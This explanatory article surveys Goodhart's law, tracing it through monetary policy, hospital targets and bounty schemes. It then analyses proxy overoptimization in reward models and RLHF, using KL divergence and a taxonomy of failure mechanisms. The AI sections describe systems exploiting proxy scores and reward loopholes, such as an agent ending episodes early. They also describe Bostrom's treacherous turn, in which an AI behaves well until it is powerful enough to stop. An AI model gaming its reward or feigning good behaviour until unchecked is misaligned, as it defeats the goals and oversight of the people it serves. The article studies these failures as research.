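# Goodhart's law and the effects of strong optimization on proxies

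## What Goodhart's law claims and how optimization is measured

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the wording most people quote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law matters in artificial intelligence because nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer helpful, so developers train systems on something they can measure instead.

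A common teaching example comes from Hanoi in 1902. In the version that von Gaudecker and Stenhammar tell their students, described in *Proxy failure*, the government wanted fewer rats and paid people for each rat tail they delivered. This relied on each tail coming from a dead rat, but once tails earned money, people could cut off the tail without killing the rat.

The government's goal was a smaller rat population. Its proxy, meaning the measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the goal, was the number of tails. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a proxy weakens its relation to the goal. If a disease had made Hanoi's rats lose their tails, the tail count would also have been a bad proxy, but this would not have been a Goodhart effect because the bounty would not have caused it.

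### Three claims of rising strength

People use the law to support at least three different claims. The mildest is that the proxy overstates progress toward the goal, as when people turn in a thousand tails but only seven hundred rats are dead. The bounty still works, but less well than the number of tails suggests. A stronger claim is that further optimization stops helping, so that a higher bounty brings in more tails but no more dead rats. The strongest is that further optimization does harm, as it would if people started breeding rats for their tails. AI researchers use the term "overoptimization" for the range where the proxy score still rises while the goal falls.

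Strathern's sentence could mean any of these, and the mildest can hold without the others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze a case where the proxy is the goal plus independent noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of goal on average, however far the optimization goes. More optimization therefore keeps helping, even though the proxy overstates the gains.

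Careful writers still present the claims together. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that performance beyond a certain amount of optimization "can plateau or degrade", though planning for a plateau is very different from planning for a decline. In a 2023 interview with the University of Bonn, researchers who had compared such failures across several disciplines said that using a proxy creates pressure away from the goal but does not necessarily make the measure useless. Each case, theorem and experiment in the following sections falls under one of the three claims, and support for the mildest is not enough to establish the strongest.

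### Reward models and the base policy

Much of the quantitative work concerns language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt and draws its answer according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of replies and record which they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each reply. Finally, they adjust the language model over many rounds of trial and scoring so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The reward model is the proxy, and the language model before this last step is the base policy ("policy" is the field's word for a rule that maps situations to actions). Measuring progress against the goal itself would require many human judgements, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large, fixed reward model in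 place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as the proxies, which made the gap between proxy and "goal" inexpensive to measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up leaves out any gap between what human judges pick and what people want.

### Measuring optimization pressure

Two of the three claims describe what happens as optimization increases, so stating them precisely requires a measure of optimization. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring it in bits. If a fraction *p* of all possible outcomes rank at least as high in a process's order of preference as the outcome it achieved, its optimization power is log₂(1/*p*). An outcome that only one in a million would match counts for about 20 bits, and each additional bit halves *p*.

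Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores how many attempts the process needed. One of them later distinguished power, which an observer can determine from the result, from effort or pressure, which depends on the particular search. In practice, someone also has to specify the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the measure for most real problems, and a contributor to a later forum thread, *How to measure optimisation power*, judged it to be of little practical use.

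The idea is much easier to apply to language models, because the base policy serves as the baseline and its probabilities are available. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio between each reply's probability under the optimized policy and its probability under the base policy, then averaging over the replies the optimized policy gives. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

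In the simplest case, a developer samples from the base policy and keeps only the top fraction q by proxy score. Each remaining reply becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so the divergence is log(1/q). Keeping the top 1 per cent gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* covers the general case, in which keeping only samples from some subset gives a divergence of minus the log of that subset's probability. This is Yudkowsky's quantity, with outcomes drawn from the base policy and ranked by the proxy.

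Best-of-n is the method that experimenters use most easily: draw n replies and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Its conventional divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived from the ranks of replies. Let u be the share of base-policy replies that a given reply beats. Under the base policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average log ratio is therefore log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n for the best of n draws. For n = 100, this gives 3.6 nats. Keeping only the top 1 per cent of replies gives about one nat more, because the best of a hundred draws falls outside the top 1 per cent more than a third of the time.

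The derivation assumes that no two replies tie. If a model always gave the same answer, best-of-100 would not change its output, so the true divergence would be zero regardless of the formula's result.

Best-of-n optimizes weakly because the formula grows with the logarithm of n. A thousand samples give 5.9 nats, and sixty thousand give about 10. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning had typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

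In reinforcement learning, the developer usually controls the optimization pressure with a penalty. Training maximizes the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy, where the developer picks β. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's base probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The smaller β is, the further the proxy score can move the system from its old behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes the hope that balancing the score against the penalty will give good outcomes even though the learned reward always contains some error.

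Aouad and colleagues instead use a hard cap, which lets the optimized policy move at most K nats from the base policy. They model the goal values of possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and show that no policy within the cap can improve on the base policy by more than σ√(2K) on average. Best-of-100 sampling moves 3.6 nats from the base, where the bound is 2.7σ. With a perfect scorer, it would gain about 2.5σ, which is close to the bound.

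The amount of data sets a second limit on the gain. With M human comparisons, and a share p of all possible replies relevant to any one prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Past that point, a larger K cannot raise the limit. This is an exact version, for one idealized model, of the claim that further optimization stops helping. The bound does not determine whether the goal then falls.

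KL divergence, measured in nats, is a fairly reliable measure of optimization within a single method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warn against comparing the two by KL. The optimization pressure that matters for Goodhart's law is movement towards high proxy scores, but KL also includes changes unrelated to the proxy. A model that switched to British spelling would increase its divergence with no gain in score, while a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal with very little divergence.

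Outside machine learning, optimization can't be measured even this precisely. Nobody knows, for example, the probability distribution of what the people of Hanoi would have done without the bounty. For institutions, one can usually say whether optimization pressure rose or fell, but not by how many bits.

### Selection, control and search

Best-of-n also differs from many optimizers in that all the candidates exist before anyone chooses. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that "optimization" covers two kinds of process that people should distinguish. A selection process can produce any candidate in its search space, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final output. A control process gets one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which takes readings and adjusts its fins during its single flight.

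The difference affects how optimization can be measured. Selection has an explicit set of candidates, so one can compare the winner with a random pick. In control, the "small target" is small only relative to the paths the missile did not take, and somebody has to decide which of those paths to count.

The clusters nest inside each other. A chess program is a controller, since every move in the game is final, but it chooses each move by searching through thousands of lines of play. Demski remarks that search of this kind is the best way anyone knows to build a powerful controller. Such a system searches inside its own model of the world, and what counts in the end is what happens in the actual one. Nesting also runs the other way, because effective controllers often come out of a selection process. Evolution produced animals like this, and training produces neural networks like this. (Training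 by small adjustments is not literally a matter of lining up finished networks and discarding the losers, but Demski counts it on the selection side.)

A proxy can come under pressure in two places. Training selects policies that score well on it, and a trained agent may also search over plans when it acts, using whatever standard it has ended up with. Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019 to call a system an optimizer only if it runs such an internal search against an explicitly represented objective. That excludes a bottle cap, which is only a product of people's optimization. Demski worries that it also excludes plants and guided missiles, which pursue outcomes quite effectively without, or possibly without, any search. The distinction is unclear in places, and Demski ends the essay "still somewhat confused" about it.

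### Whether training on a reward produces an agent that seeks it

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the standard used to train an agent is generally not the standard the agent uses afterwards. On this account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Turner imagines a person who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses reinforce recognizing and picking up rubbish. If the robot later works out that the button drives its learning, it has no evident reason to seize the button, because it was never rewarded for thinking about buttons.

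Turner agrees that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but denies that this determines what those agents pursue. Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness as such. Selecting for reward also selects, equally strongly, for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the room, training favours an agent that seeks red things just as much as one that seeks reward.

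The evolution argument shows that the inference from "selected for X" to "seeks X" can fail, but not how often it does. Turner later limited the essay's scope to model-free policy gradients, a family of methods that includes the algorithm Gao and colleagues used. The essay also doesn't analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text, as RLHF does. The pseudonymous writer gwern rejects the conclusion more broadly and, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

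Much of Goodhart's law applies whatever the agent ends up pursuing, because training selects on the proxy. If a reward model overrates long answers, training will push a language model towards long answers, even if the model has no concept of reward. Turner's objection applies to the further inference from "developers trained this system on a flawed proxy" to "this system will look for new ways to raise that proxy once it is deployed". That inference needs evidence about the agent itself, beyond a description of its training objective.

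## Evidence from monetary policy, schools and hospitals

### Money demand at the Bank of England

Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 as a specialist in monetary economics. Economists at the time were arguing about whether the demand for money was predictable. If it was, they could write an equation for how much money people and firms would hold at given incomes and interest rates. A central bank could then use the quantity of money as a guide to spending and, through spending, to inflation.

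The Bank asked Goodhart to test this on British data. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the relationship looked quite stable, both for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for £M3, a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3. It also wanted to remove the direct limits on credit that Britain's main banks had worked under more or less continuously since 1939. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, interest rates alone could replace those limits. The Treasury worried about an explosion of credit but gave way, and the new system began in 1971.

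In 1972 and 1973 broad money (£M3) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, even though interest rates reached 13 per cent in the autumn of 1973. The equation for £M3 had lasted about two years, though the one for M1 kept working. Critics blamed loose policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the reform, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying much better interest. Eventually some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money in a bank, which added to £M3 without anyone buying anything.

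Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad. Money-demand equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen to rely on. He made a joke of this in an otherwise serious paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The version he reprinted in 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person history, he calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" with only "limited empirical observation" behind it.

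There are other possible explanations for what he saw. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have upset many economic relationships whatever central banks did. Central banks had also tended to pick the measure with the most stable record, and such a measure will usually disappoint because part of its record was luck. But neither explanation easily accounts for the chosen measures doing worst, since the shocks affected every measure and losing the luck would only bring the chosen measure back level with the others.

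This first case also differs from the Hanoi rat tails, because nobody was offering a reward for £M3 and Britain had not yet published a target for it. The Bank had relied on a regularity to justify a reform, and the reform then broke that regularity by changing how banks behaved.

Britain began publishing monetary targets in 1976, under pressure from a sterling crisis. The Bank of England also brought back the "corset", a limit on the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. When the Bank first used it, at the end of 1973, growth in £M3 slowed quickly. The second time, banks were better prepared to route lending around it.

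Margaret Thatcher's government took office in 1979 and made a target for £M3 the centrepiece of its financial strategy. The Bank warned that the link between £M3 and incomes was not reliable enough for this. When the corset ended in the summer of 1980, Goodhart and his colleagues expected lending that had gone elsewhere to return to the banks. They forecast that £M3 would rise by a little over 2 per cent in one month, but it rose by nearly 5. £M3 kept growing fast in the early 1980s, and for several years the Bank worried that the extra money would be spent.

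That never happened. Inflation fell at about the rate the government had wanted, which Goodhart attributes to high interest rates, a high exchange rate and the government's readiness to confront the unions. Output also fell, briefly but sharply. The government retreated to a collection of monetary measures and gradually lost confidence in the approach. A governor of the Bank of Canada supposedly said of similar troubles, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." (Goodhart has credited the line to two different governors.)

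£M3 had become close to useless as a guide, yet inflation still fell, which was the goal. Policy looked much too loose by £M3, but advisers who looked at narrow money concluded that it had been, if anything, too tight. Obeying the £M3 target would have done harm because it meant raising interest rates further during a recession.

### How the wording changed

Goodhart's sentence is about statistical regularities, and it states only a tendency. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, dropped both the statistics and the hedge, writing that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997) drew on Hoskin for the version that people now quote, in a paper she adapted from a Cambridge lecture on the auditing of British universities. One of her examples was exam results. Once everyone expects to get an upper-second-class degree, having one reveals less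 about the student. This claim is only about the measure, since the students may have learned as much as before, or more.

### Campbell's law and the Lucas critique

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the social process it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's law therefore includes a claim missing from both Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's, that using a measure to make decisions tends to harm the process being measured.

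Jeff Rodamar concluded in 2018 that Campbell had the idea first. As *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently* summarizes his case, Campbell presented his formulations at conferences in May and October 1974, with forerunners from around 1969, while Goodhart's papers date from July 1975. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts that order and treats the two discoveries as independent. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, had more cautiously written that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence".

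In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists' estimates of how people behave under one policy may not predict the effects of another. People's behaviour depends partly on the policy in place, so they have reason to act differently when it changes. This can happen even if nobody cheats and there is no target.

Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this argument but is rather more general, because the authorities have incentives too. Once they have set a target, they want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. But he grants that Lucas's claim had a deeper analysis behind it, while his own law was just an observation.

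### Test scores, clearance rates and nails

Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", though some of it is specific. In an American experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions from the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was a better score on that test, which was more or less true. The teaching made the scores worthless as evidence of general learning, but this doesn't show whether the children learned less than they would have without the contractors.

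Police clearance rates are a clearer example of harm. A clearance rate is the share of crimes that a police department solves, and departments can raise it by not recording a complaint until they have solved the case. Campbell also cited Jerome Skolnick's study of American policing in the 1960s. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. Besides inflating the clearance rate, these deals gave guilty people shorter sentences and, when a confession was false, closed a case while the real culprit was still free.

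The best-known examples may come from Soviet industry. A nail factory would make the largest nails if its target was total weight and the smallest if its target was the number of nails, and nobody needed either. Targets could also hold output down. In the economist Alec Nove's words, "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Managers had reason not to do too well because planners based next year's target on this year's results.

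### Targets in English hospitals

The English National Health Service (NHS) targets of the early 2000s come closer to an experiment. From 2001 the Department of Health published a star rating for each NHS trust, a body that runs, for example, a hospital or an ambulance service. It calculated the ratings from about 50 kinds of target, giving most weight to a few key ones. Managers of poorly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had neither published star ratings nor such direct penalties, so *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) uses them as a comparison group.

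The reported gains were large:

- **Emergency departments:** 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours there in 2002, but only 5.3 per cent did in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the service.
- **Ambulances:** trusts had been under instructions since 1996 to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000. Once the target counted towards star ratings, the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent.
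- **Planned hospital admissions:** in March 2003 almost no patient in England had officially been waiting more than a year. The figures were 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

Patients also reported an improvement, though their accounts were less favourable than the official figures. In a survey for 2002–03, 69 per cent of emergency patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department. Two years later 77 per cent said so, while the official figure was 96 per cent. If the two surveys are comparable, waits did improve, but the official statistics overstated the improvement. This supports only the mildest of the three claims.

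Trusts also found ways to improve the figures without improving the service. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed a suspicious spike at eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entering. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting their trolleys in a hallway and calling them beds. Doctors reported in surveys that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waiting times.

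For planned admissions, auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19, including evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Misreporting on that scale probably would not explain the whole gap between England and the other countries. But even accurate waiting times would not show what hospitals had neglected in order to achieve them.

One major hospital met a target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the targets did not cover. Clinical incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think this is probably an underestimate.

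A separate study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its critical care for adults, which the ratings left out. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how far the reported improvements were genuine, or how far they were offset by worse performance elsewhere. They propose auditing the data better and making it somewhat less predictable how and when inspectors will measure performance. They don't recommend abandoning targets, because the alternatives also have problems.

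### Cobras and rats

The most famous bounty story is poorly documented. In the story, the colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their snakes, which left the country with more cobras than before. If true, it would be an excellent example of a target causing harm.

The Hanoi rat bounty is a better case because the historian Michael Vann has documented it. People cut the tails off living rats, and some raised rats for the bounty. Raising rats worked directly against the goal, but nobody can tell from the number of tails whether Hanoi ended up with more rats or fewer.

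### Which cases people write about

Targets that work without incident rarely attract case studies, because targets that go badly wrong make better stories. However, Campbell thought the American census and cost-of-living index seemed relatively resistant to distortion, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

Failures can also go unreported, because people who game a target have reason to hide it. Evidence of gaming in the NHS came to light largely by chance, through inquiries and anecdotes. Auditors identified nine trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, and five of those cases had emerged only after pressure from outsiders. The published cases can therefore show that a kind of failure happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

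It is also hard to tell whether a goal suffered unless someone measured it separately from the proxy. Britain had separate statistics for inflation, so economists could see it falling while £M3 grew. The eye hospital's incident forms recorded patients' loss of sight, which the waiting-time figures did not measure. In Texarkana, by contrast, the contractors' pay was based on test scores, which were also the programme's measure of what the children had learned.

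## The four mechanisms and the argument about AI

The worry that a machine could meet its stated objective and still ruin its owners is older than Goodhart's law. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a learning machine in charge of the button in a "push-button war". It could not learn from real wars, because gathering enough experience would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to practise on war games with rules for winning that people had written. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine could well win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including the country's survival.

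Wiener's other example was a bottle factory that runs at maximum productivity until unsold bottles bankrupt its owner, who should have stopped it six months earlier. He worried about machines' speed as well as their objectives. Draughts programs with 10 to 20 hours of practice could already beat the people who wrote them. Machines also acted faster than anyone could follow, so an owner who was able to switch one off might not find out in time that he should.

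In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI that satisfies its goal as stated, but in a way its designers never intended. In one of his examples, the goal is to make people smile, and the AI paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins.

In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky gave a statistical reason to expect such outcomes. He combined Goodhart's law with the "optimizer's curse", a result from decision analysis that whichever option looks best has probably been overestimated. An agent that maximizes a proxy therefore tends to choose outcomes that the proxy overrates. This requires no malice or interest in the errors, because the agent looks for high scores and some errors produce them. Yudkowsky expected the problem to get worse as AI became more powerful, because a wider search finds smaller loopholes.

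### The argument as a set of premises

The case for expecting harm from capable AI can be laid out like this:

1. The proxy that developers optimize does not match the goal everywhere. (Empirical, but hardly anyone disputes it.)
2. The resulting system looks for outcomes with high proxy scores. (Empirical.)
3. A more capable system can find and reach more of the possible outcomes. (Close to a definition of capability.)
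4. Among the outcomes that a very capable system can reach, the ones with the highest proxy scores are bad for the goal. (Empirical.)
5. People will not notice and correct the problem in time. (Empirical.)

If all five premises hold, a sufficiently capable system will eventually do harm by optimizing its proxy. Premise 2 is open to Turner's objection that training an agent on a reward need not make it seek that reward. Wiener's point about the speed of machines supports premise 5.

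Most of the disagreement should be about premise 4, because it depends on the strongest of the law's three claims. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* gives the example of a factory that is meant to make nails but counts straight pieces of metal. The count is a proxy in any case, but it causes trouble only if straight pieces of metal that aren't nails are easier to make than nails.

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for his curse, and he included a counterexample. If proxy and goal are positively correlated and jointly normal, more optimization keeps helping, as in the case Gao and colleagues analysed. He also noticed an asymmetry. An AI that maximized smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces and no happiness, whereas one that maximized human happiness would still produce more smiles than usual. He tentatively suggested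 that this happens because the proxy has many local peaks, and the outcome people want is at one of them while a much higher peak lies elsewhere.

### Four mechanisms

In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described three mechanisms by which a proxy fails. He replaced them with four in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). Manheim and Garrabrant later added simple models in which a "regulator" wants a high value of the goal G but can only see the proxy M. In the basic version, the regulator chooses a threshold and keeps only the states of the world where M is at or above it.

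In regressional Goodhart, M equals G plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. Garrabrant points out that if this is the only problem, one should still choose the option with the highest M. Regressional Goodhart therefore does not support premise 4.

Causal Goodhart arises when M and G are correlated but raising M does not raise G, perhaps because both depend on a third variable. If the regulator sets M directly, G does not change and the correlation disappears. For example, basketball players tend to be tall, but taking up basketball does not make a person taller.

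Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with a different goal. In one model, M equals the regulator's goal G plus an unrelated term X. The agent moves first and favours states in which its own goal multiplied by X is large. If X averages zero, this does nothing for the agent's goal across all states. But the regulator then keeps only the states with a high M, where X tends to be positive, so the agent gets more of what it wants in those states. In another version, the regulator pays the agent for raising M, as Hanoi's government did when it paid people for rat tails.

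In the remaining mechanism, extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy to values where the relation to the goal observed under ordinary conditions no longer holds. This can happen without an intervention or an adversary. Garrabrant's example uses height as a proxy for basketball ability. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and would have struggled to play basketball.

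### Two forms of extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into model insufficiency and change of regime.

In model insufficiency, one relationship holds throughout, but people have learned only a simplified version of it. The simplification is accurate enough in the range where they collected their data, but selection then moves outside that range. The paper's example is fitting a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are tiny in the observed range.

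Suppose, for instance, that the quality of a reply is x − 0.01x³, where x is some feature such as length. Someone who has only seen replies with x between 0 and 1 could use x itself as the proxy and be wrong by at most 1 per cent. Raising x to about 5.8 improves quality, but only to about 3.8. Beyond that point quality falls, reaching zero at x = 10 and then becoming negative, while the proxy keeps rising.

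In a change of regime, the relationship between G and M is different in another range. In the model, G equals M plus one constant up to some threshold and M plus a different constant above it. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its highest readings go with more damage than the pattern from ordinary days suggests. Even perfect knowledge of ordinary days would not reveal this. With model insufficiency, by contrast, more precise data from the familiar range could in principle expose the missing terms.

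Neither form guarantees that strong optimization ends in harm. In the regime model, G can drop at the threshold, but it then rises again with M, so the lasting effect depends on the size of the drop and how much further M can rise. *Goodhart Taxonomy* has another example, in which the gain disappears without turning into a loss. Proxy and goal are correlated normal variables, but only combinations inside a large circle are possible. Choosing the sample with the highest proxy score improves both at first as the number of samples grows. With enough samples, though, the chosen sample lies at the edge of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is only average, because the boundary now determines the result instead of the correlation.

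### An example with three replies

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which optimization leads to a worse result than no optimization. A language model has three possible replies to a prompt. A reply's quality is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy gives 60 per cent weight to quality and 40 per cent to an irrelevant feature that the reward model happens to reward.

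| Reply | Base probability | Quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks excellent under the base policy. Its correlation with quality is 0.88, because the proxy ranks A above B, and C rarely appears. A tester who read 50 replies would have a 36 per cent chance of never seeing C.

Now apply best-of-n. The procedure returns C if at least one of the n draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It returns B only if every draw is B, with probability 0.49ⁿ, and otherwise it returns A. Average quality is therefore

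0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| Replies drawn (n) | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

A little selection mostly replaces B with A, which improves quality. Quality peaks at n = 4. After that, B is almost gone, and further selection mostly replaces A with C. From n = 19 onward, the user would be better off with a single random reply, even though the proxy score is still rising.

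Gans analyses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and shows that average quality approaches 0.4 as the penalty weight β shrinks to zero. With the same numbers, quality first rises to about 0.86, near β = 0.035, then falls below the base policy's once β is under about 0.008. The rise and fall therefore isn't limited to best-of-n.

The example proves that a proxy can be highly correlated with quality and still do harm under strong optimization. It doesn't show how common this is, because Gans chose the numbers, and the result depends on C beating A by just 0.02 on the proxy. If C scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, drawing more replies would bring average quality ever closer to 0.9, and no amount of selection would do harm. The example also illustrates premise 4 on a small scale. The effect of strong selection depends on which reply scores highest, and the correlation of 0.88 is little help in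 predicting that because it comes almost entirely from comparing A with B.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that as optimization gets stronger, regressional problems tend to appear first, followed by causal, then extremal, then adversarial ones. They warn that solving the early ones can therefore give false confidence. The warning seems right, but the order is only rough. In the three-reply example, quality starts to fall after only about half a nat of KL divergence, because C is rare but not very rare. It also took little optimization power for people in Hanoi to start cutting the tails off living rats. Demski and Garrabrant mean a different sort of adversary, one that arises inside the search itself, because a large enough space of candidate solutions will include some that pursue strategies of their own.

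### Are these the right categories?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't really Goodhart's law. If seven-footers are better at basketball on average than people of 6 feet 3, height is as good a guide among the very tall as it was before. It was always an imperfect measure, and selection hasn't made it a worse one. (The correlation does usually shrink within a selected group, but only because the group is less varied, and the critic doubts that this is what Garrabrant meant.)

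This objection is hard to dismiss because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and adding normal noise doesn't cause a collapse. They also acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. There is still a practical reason to keep regressional Goodhart on the list, since people make plans using the inflated figures. But including it doesn't mean that all four mechanisms are dangerous in the same way.

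The same critic thought "adversarial" was too broad, and the examples support this. Garrabrant uses the category both for aspiring basketball professionals who lie about their height and for what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop. Measuring the players' height would solve the first problem but not the second. The critic later accepted the category but still wanted to subdivide it.

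Another complaint was that the definition of "adversarial" refers to agents, while the other definitions refer to statistical relationships. This makes it hard to show that the classes don't overlap, or that together they cover everything. The critic eventually accepted the mixture as probably the best anyone could do. Manheim, replying under the post, agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He added that, according to his later work, every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure mode caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure and the other three terms describe how it happened, so one event can belong to two classes.

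Goodhart's own case seems to involve two of the mechanisms. *Goodhart Taxonomy* names adversarial Goodhart as the primary mechanism behind the original law, and British banks did have goals of their own when they began competing for deposits in 1971. But the Bank of England's reform set them competing, so the collapse of the £M3 equation looks causal too. The banks did not need to know that the Bank was relying on £M3 for the equation to fail.

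As for completeness, Garrabrant claimed only that there were "at least" four mechanisms. One example in the critic's post is hard to fit into the four. A programmer was training an agent to navigate a room, and walking out of bounds ended the attempt without a penalty. Staying inside brought plenty of negative reward and very little positive reward, so the agent learned to end its attempts quickly. Garrabrant's definitions start from a proxy that people have already seen to correlate with the goal, but this programmer had simply written a reward with a loophole, and it may never have correlated with the goal.

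### A rival typology and a hard case

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz presents an alternative from the research group Convergence Analysis. It starts from a causal diagram in which an intervention affects a target and the target affects a measure. People can be wrong about the diagram's structure, meaning which arrows exist. For example, drugs that remove amyloid plaques may not help Alzheimer's patients if the plaques are only a symptom. People can also have the right arrows but the wrong function, as when researchers believed that light drinking improved health because they had overlooked how many non-drinkers used to drink heavily. Or they can misjudge the randomness, for example by underestimating how often very severe accidents happen.

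Each kind of error can also have one of three causes. The belief may have been false from the start, it may have gone out of date, or the intervention may have disrupted something the diagram left out. In this scheme, extremal Goodhart is an error of function, causal Goodhart is an error of structure, and adversarial Goodhart is a case where the world has changed between learning and acting. The scheme is less convincing for regressional Goodhart, which Mateusz explains by an arrow directly from the intervention to the measure. Best-of-n has no such arrow, because choosing a reply does not change its score.

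The two schemes also classify different things. Mateusz counts something as a Goodhart failure only if people who see the result realize they should have intervened differently, and he traces all such failures to ignorance or a shortage of computation. Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal Goodhart requires no mistake. Enough windmills in one place will slow the wind and break the old relationship between site and wind speed, even if the builder knows this. They can both be right, since a builder who allows for the effect has broken the relationship without making a bad decision. But Mateusz's typology of mistaken decisions is broad, and includes examples that don't involve optimizing a proxy, such as the belief before Kepler that planets moved in circles.

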